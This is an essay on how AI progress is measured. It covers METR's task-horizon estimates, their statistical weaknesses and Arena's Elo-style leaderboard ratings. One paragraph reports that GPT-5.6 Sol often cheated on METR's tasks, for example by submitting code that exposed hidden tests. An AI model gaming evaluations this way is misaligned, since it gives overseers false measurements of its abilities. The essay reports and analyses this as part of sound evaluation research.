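The horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite contains many tasks the model can do and many it cannot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR struggled to put an upper bound on its horizon. METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thought the model was a large advance but wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12 hours literally.

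The expanded suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none of them longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. According to METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR has also probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. It calculates that correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though it considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

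These errors matter more over short periods. Suppose the time estimates for long tasks are twice as long as they should be, and the latest model's horizon is therefore doubled too. Correcting the error would remove one doubling. There were about 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so the doubling time would become about 8% longer. There were only six from GPT-4o, which has a 5-minute horizon on the new suite, to Opus 4.5, so the doubling time over that period would become 20% longer. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 could come from errors of this kind.

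A few tasks can also change the latest estimates a lot. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that decided which model was ahead in 2025. Leaving out the 15% of METR's tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the answers.

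A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had originally failed a few of these very easy tasks, and the logistic curve could fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

METR called the expanded suite "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report*. Since May 2026, the web page where METR posts its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

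In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different horizons, depending on how it counted cheating. The model often cheated, for example by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. The highest value is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

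### Constant hazard and other curves

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler curve. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Each additional stretch of length h halves the probability of success, and doubling a task's length squares that probability. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work might not manage two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Success rates would fall this way if long tasks consisted of many steps and the agent could not recover from a mistake at any of them.

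The table compares the two curves for an agent with a horizon of one hour, using β = 0.86 for the logistic curve.

| Length of task | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 64% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% | 25% |
| 5 hours | 20% | 3% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Under constant hazard, the 80% horizon is always ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. His constant-hazard model also explains why the two horizons double at the same pace, since halving the failure rate per minute doubles both. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon under constant hazard, and about 16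 months after it under the logistic curve with β = 0.86.

Ord judged by eye that his one-parameter curve fits about as well as the two-parameter logistic curve, and he called for a formal comparison. His model fits the human data less well. Human baseliners succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the average mixes strong and weak baseliners. Similarly, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make an agent's success rate fall more slowly than his formula predicts.

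METR later tried a range of other curves on Opus 4.6, including the Weibull curve, of which Ord's is a special case. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5, usually lowering it, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2, usually raising it. These changes are generally largest for the newest models, so switching to a curve that lowers their 50% horizons would make recent progress look slower.

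Of the versions compared, a logistic curve with a single β for all models best predicted results on tasks held out of the fit, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. With β fixed, METR's fitting method picks the h at which the predicted weighted number of passes equals the actual number. Raising h raises every predicted success rate, so horizons rank models exactly as their weighted scores do. This supports a complaint in *How to game the METR plot* that the horizon may add little information beyond accuracy. The human times only convert the scores into minutes, but a doubling claim depends entirely on that conversion.

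Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with human time, without assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship is close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The number of minutes still doubles in the ordinary sense, but equal numbers of doublings do not represent equal steps in difficulty.

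### What one doubling says

The suite consists mainly of self-contained software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark. The baseliners are skilled but know little or nothing about the project when they start each task. If METR reports that the 50% horizon has doubled from two hours to four, the fitted curve now crosses 50% at tasks that take such people four hours instead of two. With β unchanged at 0.86, the odds of success have risen by a factor of 2^0.86 ≈ 1.8 at every task length, so a success rate of 25% has become 38%.

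A time horizon describes average success over tasks of similar length. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A batch of 1,000 one-hour problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time.

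A different set of tasks would give a different horizon. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded an estimated 46% of the time in October 2026 on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Models did badly on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

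## What a doubling of the task horizon does and does not show

METR measures task length by timing people, and other people would need more or less time for the same tasks, so the doubling time may depend on whom METR hires. Even if it does not, a system that can do tasks twice as long may not be twice as capable. Most of the dispute over METR's chart is about how to infer capability from task length.

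### Slower people and uneven clocks

If METR had hired people who took three times as long on every task, every horizon would triple, but the doubling time would still be 207 days.

The doubling time does change if the new baseliners are slower by a larger factor on some tasks than on others. Suppose they need a·t^b minutes for a task that took the original baseliners t minutes. A horizon of h then becomes a·h^b, which divides the doubling time by b, as on a log-interval scale. If a is 1 and b is 1.25, the new baseliners take the same time as the original ones on one-minute tasks, 1.8 times as long on ten-minute tasks, and 3.2 times as long on 100-minute tasks. For the same AI models, the doubling time falls from 207 days to about 166.

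Forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. On those figures, AI reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

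### Contractors, maintainers and annotators

METR has some evidence of how much the time a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's code repositories and timed both the maintainers, who knew the code, and outside contractors, who did not.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
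| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 |

The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long, and the ratio was smallest on the longest issue, issue 8. That low ratio is weak evidence, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could use it, and finishing it would have taken more time. Four issues, three of them the same length, cannot establish a value for b.

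The AI models did roughly as well as METR's curves predict from the contractors' times, but worse than the curves predict from the maintainers' times. For example, Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did this in five minutes, but no model succeeded in about 30 attempts. This gives METR a reason to prefer the contractors' times.

Results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, show how uneven time estimates can change a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it using the benchmark's own estimates, for which annotators had sorted the bugs into four groups by how long an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code would need to fix them. With these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks with models from 2024.

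To check the annotators' estimates, METR timed its contractors on six of the bugs. Four came from the group estimated to take under 15 minutes, to which Kwa and colleagues had assigned a length of 3.9 minutes. These took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes, about eight times the assigned length. The other two had an assigned length of two hours and took about 2.2 hours on average.

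In a power law through these two points, the contractors' time rises as the annotators' estimate to the power 0.4. Conversely, the annotators' estimate rises as the contractors' time to the power 2.5, so horizons based on the annotators' estimates should double about 2.5 times as fast. That would shorten a doubling time of 143 days to 58, which is more than enough to account for the observed 70. The horizons of individual models also fit this. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the horizon rose by a factor of 4.6 on METR's tasks (2.2 doublings) and by a factor of 43 on SWE-bench Verified (5.4 doublings). Six timed bugs are a very small sample, and the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in the software around the models. Still, the difference between 70 and 143 days probably comes more from how human time was measured than from AI progress.

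METR's time measurements have a smaller problem of this kind. Its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead shifts the zero, like the faulty clock in the first section. If five minutes of every recorded time were overhead, a rise in the horizon from 10 to 320 minutes would really be one from 5 to 315. The horizon would have doubled about six times instead of five, so the doubling time would be about a sixth shorter.

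### How large the error could be

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the baseline times are too poor to support any trend. METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that it had about three successful attempts per task. It also paid them by the hour, and although they could earn bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest, he thinks most still had a financial reason to work slowly.

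Paying people by the hour need not affect the doubling time if it slows them by the same proportion on every task. Witkin makes the stronger claim that the errors vary with task length. He expects specialists to do very short tasks about as fast as METR's baseliners but long ones much faster. In that case b is below 1 and the true doubling time is longer than METR's. In the comparisons with maintainers and annotators, familiarity with the code helped most on short tasks, which points in the opposite direction. But none of those tasks took a contractor longer than about three hours, so they do not test his prediction for tasks that take a day or more.

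Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, gave a general reply in notes that METR published in January 2026. Task lengths span a range of roughly 10,000 to one, so even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time. In terms of b, if baseliners overstated the longest tasks by four times as much as the shortest, b would be about 1.15, and a true doubling time of 207 days would be measured as 180. A tenfold discrepancy would give b = 1.25, because 10,000^0.25 is 10. Errors of this size are possible, but correcting for them would not lengthen a seven-month doubling time to two years.

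The protection is weaker over a shorter range. A tenfold discrepancy across tasks that differ in length by a factor of 100 gives b = 1.5 and changes the doubling time by a third. Kwa also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the longer tasks, most of which have no human baseline, are too high or too low as a group.

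*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from outside METR, treated the human times as uncertain instead of exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction when the error in the human times was as large as the typical difference between people, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one.

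### Whether human time is exponential in difficulty

Even a perfect clock would leave the question of what a minute is worth. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that horizons may grow exponentially while AI ability grows in a straight line, because human working time itself rises exponentially with difficulty. He writes the relationship roughly as

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

A task that is one unit harder takes the same person ten times as long, and a person who is one unit more able takes a tenth of the time on the same task. For a person whose ability is 0, tasks of 60, 120, 240 and 480 minutes have difficulties of 1.78, 2.08, 2.38 and 2.68, so each doubling of the time adds 0.30 to the difficulty. If an AI agent's horizon doubles every seven months, the difficulty of the tasks it can do rises by 0.30 every seven months. That is a linear increase, which has no constant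 doubling time.

Time could plausibly behave like this because large tasks often consist of several smaller ones, which consist of smaller ones again. Suppose a function takes a programmer 15 minutes, a module contains four functions, a program four modules and a system four programs. The four levels then take 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours, so equal steps in level correspond to exponential growth in hours.

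Lewis points out that he could recall an entry in the multiplication table much faster than a child could work it out, and that a doctoral exam question in mathematics would take him vastly longer than it would take a doctoral student. He doubts that anyone would say the gaps in ability are as large as the gaps in time. He also notes that METR's data form a nearly straight line if you plot each model's overall score instead of its horizon, with each doubling corresponding to about six percentage points of score.

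The plot of scores only weakly supports his view, because its shape depends on how METR chose its tasks. The suite has tasks that take seconds, minutes and hours, so each doubling of the horizon brings a similar number of new tasks within reach. If most of the tasks took around eight hours, scores would stay low for years and then jump suddenly, even with the same models and horizons.

Research on response times offers better support. People's times on test questions are roughly log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern among METR's baseliners. In a model that the psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed in 2006, the logarithm of a person's time on a question equals the time the question demands minus the person's speed, plus random variation. This has the same form as Lewis's equation. Because the model uses the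 logarithm of time, differences between people multiply the time instead of adding to it.

Van der Linden's model gives each person a speed. Psychometricians estimate ability separately, from the answers a person gets right, and a faster person need not have higher ability. The model defines equal steps of speed as equal ratios of time, so it is not evidence that equal ratios of time are equal steps of anything else. It does support the idea that one group of people takes a constant multiple of another group's time. If Lewis's equation were exactly right, changing the baseliners' ability would multiply every task length by the same factor, and the doubling time would not depend on whom METR hired. But the ratios between contractors' and maintainers' times ranged from 5.5 to 19, which suggests that the equation is only a rough approximation.

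In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that response time, unlike IQ scores, measures mental ability on a scale with a true zero and a standard physical unit. Someone who answers correctly in half the time is twice as fast, and we can say so without a norm group or a bell curve. On this view, minutes would measure mental performance directly, and exponential growth in the task horizon would be exponential growth in a real quantity.

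Jensen's case does not transfer easily to task horizons, because he timed the people whose ability he wanted to measure, whereas METR times people to measure the ability of machines. The minutes describe the tasks, and an AI agent that does a four-hour task in ten minutes does not score higher for its speed. Lewis objects that even for people, response speed is only weakly related to general intelligence, and twice as fast does not mean twice as clever. He concedes, though, that our intuitions about ability could compress the real differences, as perceived loudness compresses sound intensity, in which case time would be the true scale. The data on humans cannot settle this, because both readings predict the same times.

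### When the latest gain exceeds all earlier progress

Lewis also argues against treating minutes as units of ability. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If each minute were an equal amount of ability, the 426 minutes gained in this one update would be a bigger advance than the 293 minutes gained from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

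These two horizons are uncertain. If its horizon were 5 hours, the lower end of the interval Lee reported, Opus 4.6 would barely beat Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the argument does not depend on this pair, because any quantity that doubles from h to 2h gains as much as it had accumulated since zero. Lewis finds the same oddity in other comparisons, such as a gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 about 30 times as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

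Multiplying the horizon by a constant does not change the relative sizes of the gains. If METR's tasks are too clean, and a horizon of ten hours really means one hour of ordinary work, every gain shrinks tenfold and the last one is still larger than the rest combined. The proportions can change only if the relationship between minutes and ability is curved. The table gives the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 under four assumptions about that relationship.

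| Ability rises with | Gain from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, compared with all earlier progress |
|---|---|
| the horizon itself | 145% |
| its square root | 57% |
| its fourth root | 25% |
| its logarithm, counting from GPT-2's 2 seconds | 10% |

Most people would find 145% absurd but would accept 10% or 25%, so the argument does count against treating each added minute as an equal step of ability. It does not show that the logarithm is right, because if ability were the fourth root of the horizon, it would still double, every 28 months instead of every seven. It rules out the steepest relationships and leaves the choice among the others to intuition.

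It also does not count against the claim about task length. When engineers double the number of transistors on a chip, they add as many as the previous chip had, and that is no reason to doubt the count. The result looks absurd only if a chip with twice as many transistors must be twice as useful. Similarly, if METR's estimates are right, Opus 4.6 can do tasks about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5 can. The mistake is to assume that 426 minutes of horizon near the top of the scale are worth as much as 426 minutes at the bottom.

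### Length is not the same as difficulty

Scholl (2025) questions in *The "Length" of "Horizons"* whether minutes measure difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. Some tasks are hard because they need a great deal of energy or calculation, others because they require persuading someone or having a new idea, and Scholl doubts that one unit of time can measure the difficulty of them all.

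METR defends its use of task length on empirical grounds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses length because agents seem to fail at stringing many steps together more often than they lack the skills for single steps. In the original suite, the logarithm of the time humans needed accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. A commenter on Scholl's post compared the horizon trend to the scaling laws that relate a language model's prediction error to its size, which are useful without any theory of why they hold.

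This is a good answer for the kind of task METR uses, but not for Shannon and Amundsen. The 80% also applies to averages over tasks. After Kwa and colleagues removed the effect of length, the correlation between different models' results on individual tasks was still 0.38. So some tasks are harder for AI models in general than their length suggests, and others are easier.

A change that makes a task take longer for people can make it easier for an AI agent, as an experiment with one of METR's tasks shows. The task is to search a set of folders for a fact in a research report. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. Human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name exactly as the question gave it, found nothing because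 the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

Scholl also suspects a bias in the tasks METR can include. Because a computer marks them, each task needs a precise test of success. Problems with such tests may be easier in general, and developers can train models on them directly. Newsroom America gives the same explanation for recent progress in coding and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, so they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. In METR's November 2026 update, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

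If the bias were a constant handicap for real work, it would shorten horizons without changing the doubling time. METR looked for one by rating its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring, irreversible mistakes and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. Witkin points out that no model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply that the trend was similar in both halves. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, whether messy or not.

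The reply holds only for the tasks METR used. Their average messiness was 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data on messier tasks inside the company and finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and its mix of tasks may have changed. But if the difference lasts, the handicap is not constant, and METR's doubling time does not apply to that kind of work.

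### Different domains, different horizons

METR has found similar horizons in software and mathematics, but horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At METR's January 2026 estimate of one doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023, visual computer use would be about two years behind software. Kwa gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

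That figure assumes that both domains improve at the same rate, but METR later found that growth rates differ between domains, so the gap could close or widen. There is also no obvious way to average the domains into one horizon for AI in general. If half of METR's tasks were visual, the horizon of a strong programming model would fall sharply. Improving the model's vision would then raise the combined horizon sharply, even if its programming stayed the same.

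The method may not work at all on some collections of tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the success rate of AI models. One would expect models to succeed less often on higher-priced jobs, because those jobs should take engineers longer. Kwa says he still does not know why there is no correlation. Prices may follow hours only loosely, since clients also pay for urgency or scarce skills, or length may not predict difficulty for AI on these jobs.

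If task length had no effect on success, METR's curve would be flat, with a slope β of zero. Success would not cross 50% at any particular length, so there would be no horizon to double. The doubling claim is therefore meaningful only for collections of tasks in which longer tasks are harder for AI. METR's suite is such a collection, and Kwa accordingly limits his claim to software and research tasks, for which he stands by a doubling every six to seven months over the long run.

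### Why the horizon could become infinite

Suppose a future system could do every task that human experts can do, however long, with a success rate of at least 50%. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would not fall below 50% at any length. Kwa and colleagues stress that such a system need not be arbitrarily capable. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Its doubling times must shrink towards zero as the system's completion approaches.

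The horizon's doubling time can fall while ability improves at a constant pace. Suppose a system needs 8 more units of ability to match people at every length of task, gains one unit a year, and has a horizon inversely proportional to the remaining gap. The horizon doubles each time the gap halves, which takes four years from 8 to 4, two years from 4 to 2, one year from 2 to 1, and six months from 1 to 0.5. In this case, a falling doubling time is a sign that the system is approaching the point where it matches people at every length of task.

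Ord's half-life model describes an agent that never recovers from a mistake. If an agent catches mistakes as fast as it makes them, task length may have little effect on whether it succeeds. Developers could reach that point through steady improvement in error correction, and the horizon would then jump suddenly.

Forecasts depend heavily on when doubling times start to shrink and how quickly they shrink. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that a milestone is 15 doublings away, which would lengthen a five-hour horizon to about 80 working years.

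| Each doubling takes | Time to complete 15 doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 2.6 years |
| the same time as the one before | 5 years |
| 10% more time than the one before | 10.6 years |

In the first row the doublings add up to an infinite horizon after 40 months, while in the last row the horizon always stays finite. Given the errors in METR's estimates, a forecaster would struggle to tell the rows apart from the first three or four doublings alone.

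The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of AI timelines with a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Kwa reports that changing this number can move the model's date for the first Automated Coder, an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. He adds that there is little data on its value. Past horizons do not determine the value, because a trend that will later curve upwards can look straight on a logarithmic chart for a long time.

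### Automation

A longer horizon should make an AI agent more useful, but how much more useful can't be calculated from the horizon alone. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR went from finding that AI slowed software engineers by 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by 20%. Newsroom America reports that METR claimed in a heavily redacted November 2026 study that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

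Kwa explains that a company needs to know how long its staff spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves. A 50% success rate is also far too low for some work. Kwa thinks that when a mistake is costly and hard to spot, a task may be worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

He therefore warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Suppose an engineer uses an agent on a 16-hour project and has to step in for 20 minutes every two hours. The eight interventions take 160 minutes. With twice the horizon, the agent might need help only every four hours, but by then it has written twice as much code and its mistakes are harder to fix. If each intervention now takes 30 minutes, the four of them take two hours, so the engineer's work on the project has fallen by a quarter.

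## Elo-style ratings and the odds behind them

Task horizons have a true zero because they are measured in human working time. For chess-style ratings, the true zero comes from the odds of winning, which can be estimated from a record of who beat whom, without any timings. Some AI leaderboards rank models this way, by asking people to compare two models' answers to the same prompt.

### Deriving the rating

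The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive number, its strength s, and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds of A beating B are s_A / s_B. A competitor of strength 6 beats one of strength 2 three times out of four, which is odds of three to one.

Arpad Elo, a physicist who designed a rating system for American chess, wanted numbers that players could compare by subtraction. The modern version of his rating is a logarithm of strength:

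R = 400 · log₁₀ s + c

Subtracting one player's rating from another's removes the constant c and gives s_A / s_B = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400). Substituting this into the first formula gives the one that chess websites use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Because c cancels, game results can't determine it. A player rated 2,800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1,400. The 1,400-point gap means odds of 10^3.5, or about 3,160 to one. If a chess federation subtracted 1,000 points from everyone, their ratings would be 1,800 and 400. The ratio between the ratings would rise from 2 to 4.5, but the odds would stay the same.

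Strengths have a true zero, since a player of strength zero would lose every game. Their unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every strength by ten changes no odds. They are therefore on a ratio scale, so doubling is meaningful. When a player's strength doubles, their rating rises by 400 · log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120 points, and their odds double against every opponent whose strength has not changed. How much their chance of winning rises depends on the opponent.

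| Chance of winning at first | After 120 points | After 240 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% |

Elo ratings support a legitimate doubling claim about odds. A player who gains 120 points a year doubles her odds against any fixed opponent every year, and one who gains g points a year doubles them every 120/g years. If a website used 200 in the Elo formula instead of 400, a doubling would take 60 points, but players would also gain points half as fast, so the doubling time would not change.

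### The odds on a current leaderboard

Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, runs a widely used leaderboard of this kind. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or calls a tie. On 22 November 2026 the text board covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. The company has published the software behind its boards. The software fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and adjusts for the style of the answers.

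The next table uses ratings that Arena published in autumn 2026 for GPT-4 and five later models that were at or near the top when they came out. The reference is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose rating of 1,288 comes from the same fit as the other ratings.

| Model | Date | Rating | Odds against GPT-4 | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1,288 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1,322 | 1.2 | 55% |
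| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1,346 | 1.4 | 58% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1,402 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1,486 | 3.1 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 1,522 | 3.8 | 79% |

The best rating rose by 234 points in about 42 months, or 66 points a year, so the best model's odds of beating GPT-4 doubled every 22 months on average. The pace implied a doubling time of 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 16 months between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, and 35 months since then. The last figure rests on a gain of only 36 points, and Arena's margins of error are four or five points per model, so it could be anywhere from about 30 to 42 months.

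A separate set of comparisons offers a partial check on the win rates that ratings imply. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* data set, GPT-4 compares 72 models' answers to 500 prompts with those of a single baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The table compares its average verdicts with the win rates implied by Arena's ratings, both from the leaderboard that includes ties and from a second version that excludes them.

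| Model | Arena, with ties | Arena, without ties | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 62% | 70% | 71% |
| o1-preview | 64% | 72% | 78% |

All three columns put the models in the same order, but the judge's gaps, converted into points, are about twice as large as Arena's with ties included and 10% to 30% larger than Arena's with ties excluded. The check is weak because GPT-4 may judge answers differently from human voters and the prompts are harder than ordinary chat. Still, if the factor of two also held for the newest models, the odds of beating GPT-4 would double every 11 months instead of every 22.

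### Ties and style

Much of that difference comes from ties, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't include. The usual remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose A wins 60 votes, loses 10 and ties 30. Counting the ties as half wins gives 75 to 25, or odds of three to one. Dropping them gives odds of six to one. Counting ties moves the odds closer to even, especially for pairs that tie often.

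On Arena, ties make up about 31% of the votes involving GPT-4 and 24% of those involving Gemini 4 Argon. In the version of the board that leaves out ties, Arena rates GPT-4 at 1,202 and Argon at 1,547. Excluding ties widens the gap from 234 points to 345, raises the odds from 3.8 to 7.3, and shortens the doubling time from 22 months to 15. Both versions cover the same models and voters, but the one without ties tracks the odds only among people who had a preference.

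The doubling time also depends on whether the ratings are corrected for style. Voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena estimates the effect of such features and removes it. Argon leads GPT-4o by 176 points in the corrected table and by 226 points in a slightly earlier Arena table without the correction. The odds between these two models therefore doubled every 20 months with the correction and every 15 months without it. A developer who wants to know which chatbot users will prefer might choose the raw votes, since users respond to style, while someone who cares about the content of the answers would choose the corrected ratings.

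### The shape of the curve

The 120-point rule also depends on the logistic curve. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The US Chess Federation later switched to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. The two curves give similar predictions for well-matched players but different ones for mismatched players.

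| Rating gap | Odds, logistic curve | Odds, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 241 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 361 | 8 | 8.9 |
| 482 | 16 | 22 |
| 800 | 100 | about 430 |

With the normal curve, no fixed number of points doubles the odds. A player who gained 120 points a year would double her odds in the first year against an opponent who started as her equal and stayed at the same rating, and multiply them by about 2.4 in the fourth. The choice of curve hardly affects the odds between GPT-4 and Argon, which are only 234 points apart. It would matter a great deal for a claim that a model has become 400 times as strong as a much earlier one.

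### One strength for every opponent

The model also assumes that a single number describes each competitor's strength against all others, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at four to one. No set of strengths can reproduce the results of rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but paper beats rock.

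AI leaderboards depend heavily on such chains. Arena cannot collect votes on a model after its developer retires it, so Argon has probably never faced the GPT-4 of 2023. The 3.8-to-one odds come from comparisons among models that overlapped in time. Multiplying GPT-4o's odds of 1.4 against GPT-4 by Argon's odds of 2.75 against GPT-4o gives the same 3.8. This product can differ from the odds in a direct contest if newer models are strong mainly on the prompts where their immediate predecessors were weak.

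A model's lead can depend on the type of prompt. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall text board by seven points and its board for software prompts by one point. Odds against a fixed opponent therefore apply only to a particular mixture of prompts. If more users began asking about software, the odds between two unchanged models could change.

### A changing pool of voters and models

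Every chess game follows the same rules, but on Arena the voters write the prompts and the company decides which votes count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that in May 2026 the company began to include votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into contests between two models for two months. These chats contained longer and harder prompts with more coding. Users who skipped the vote were left out of the data, so the new source supplied no ties.

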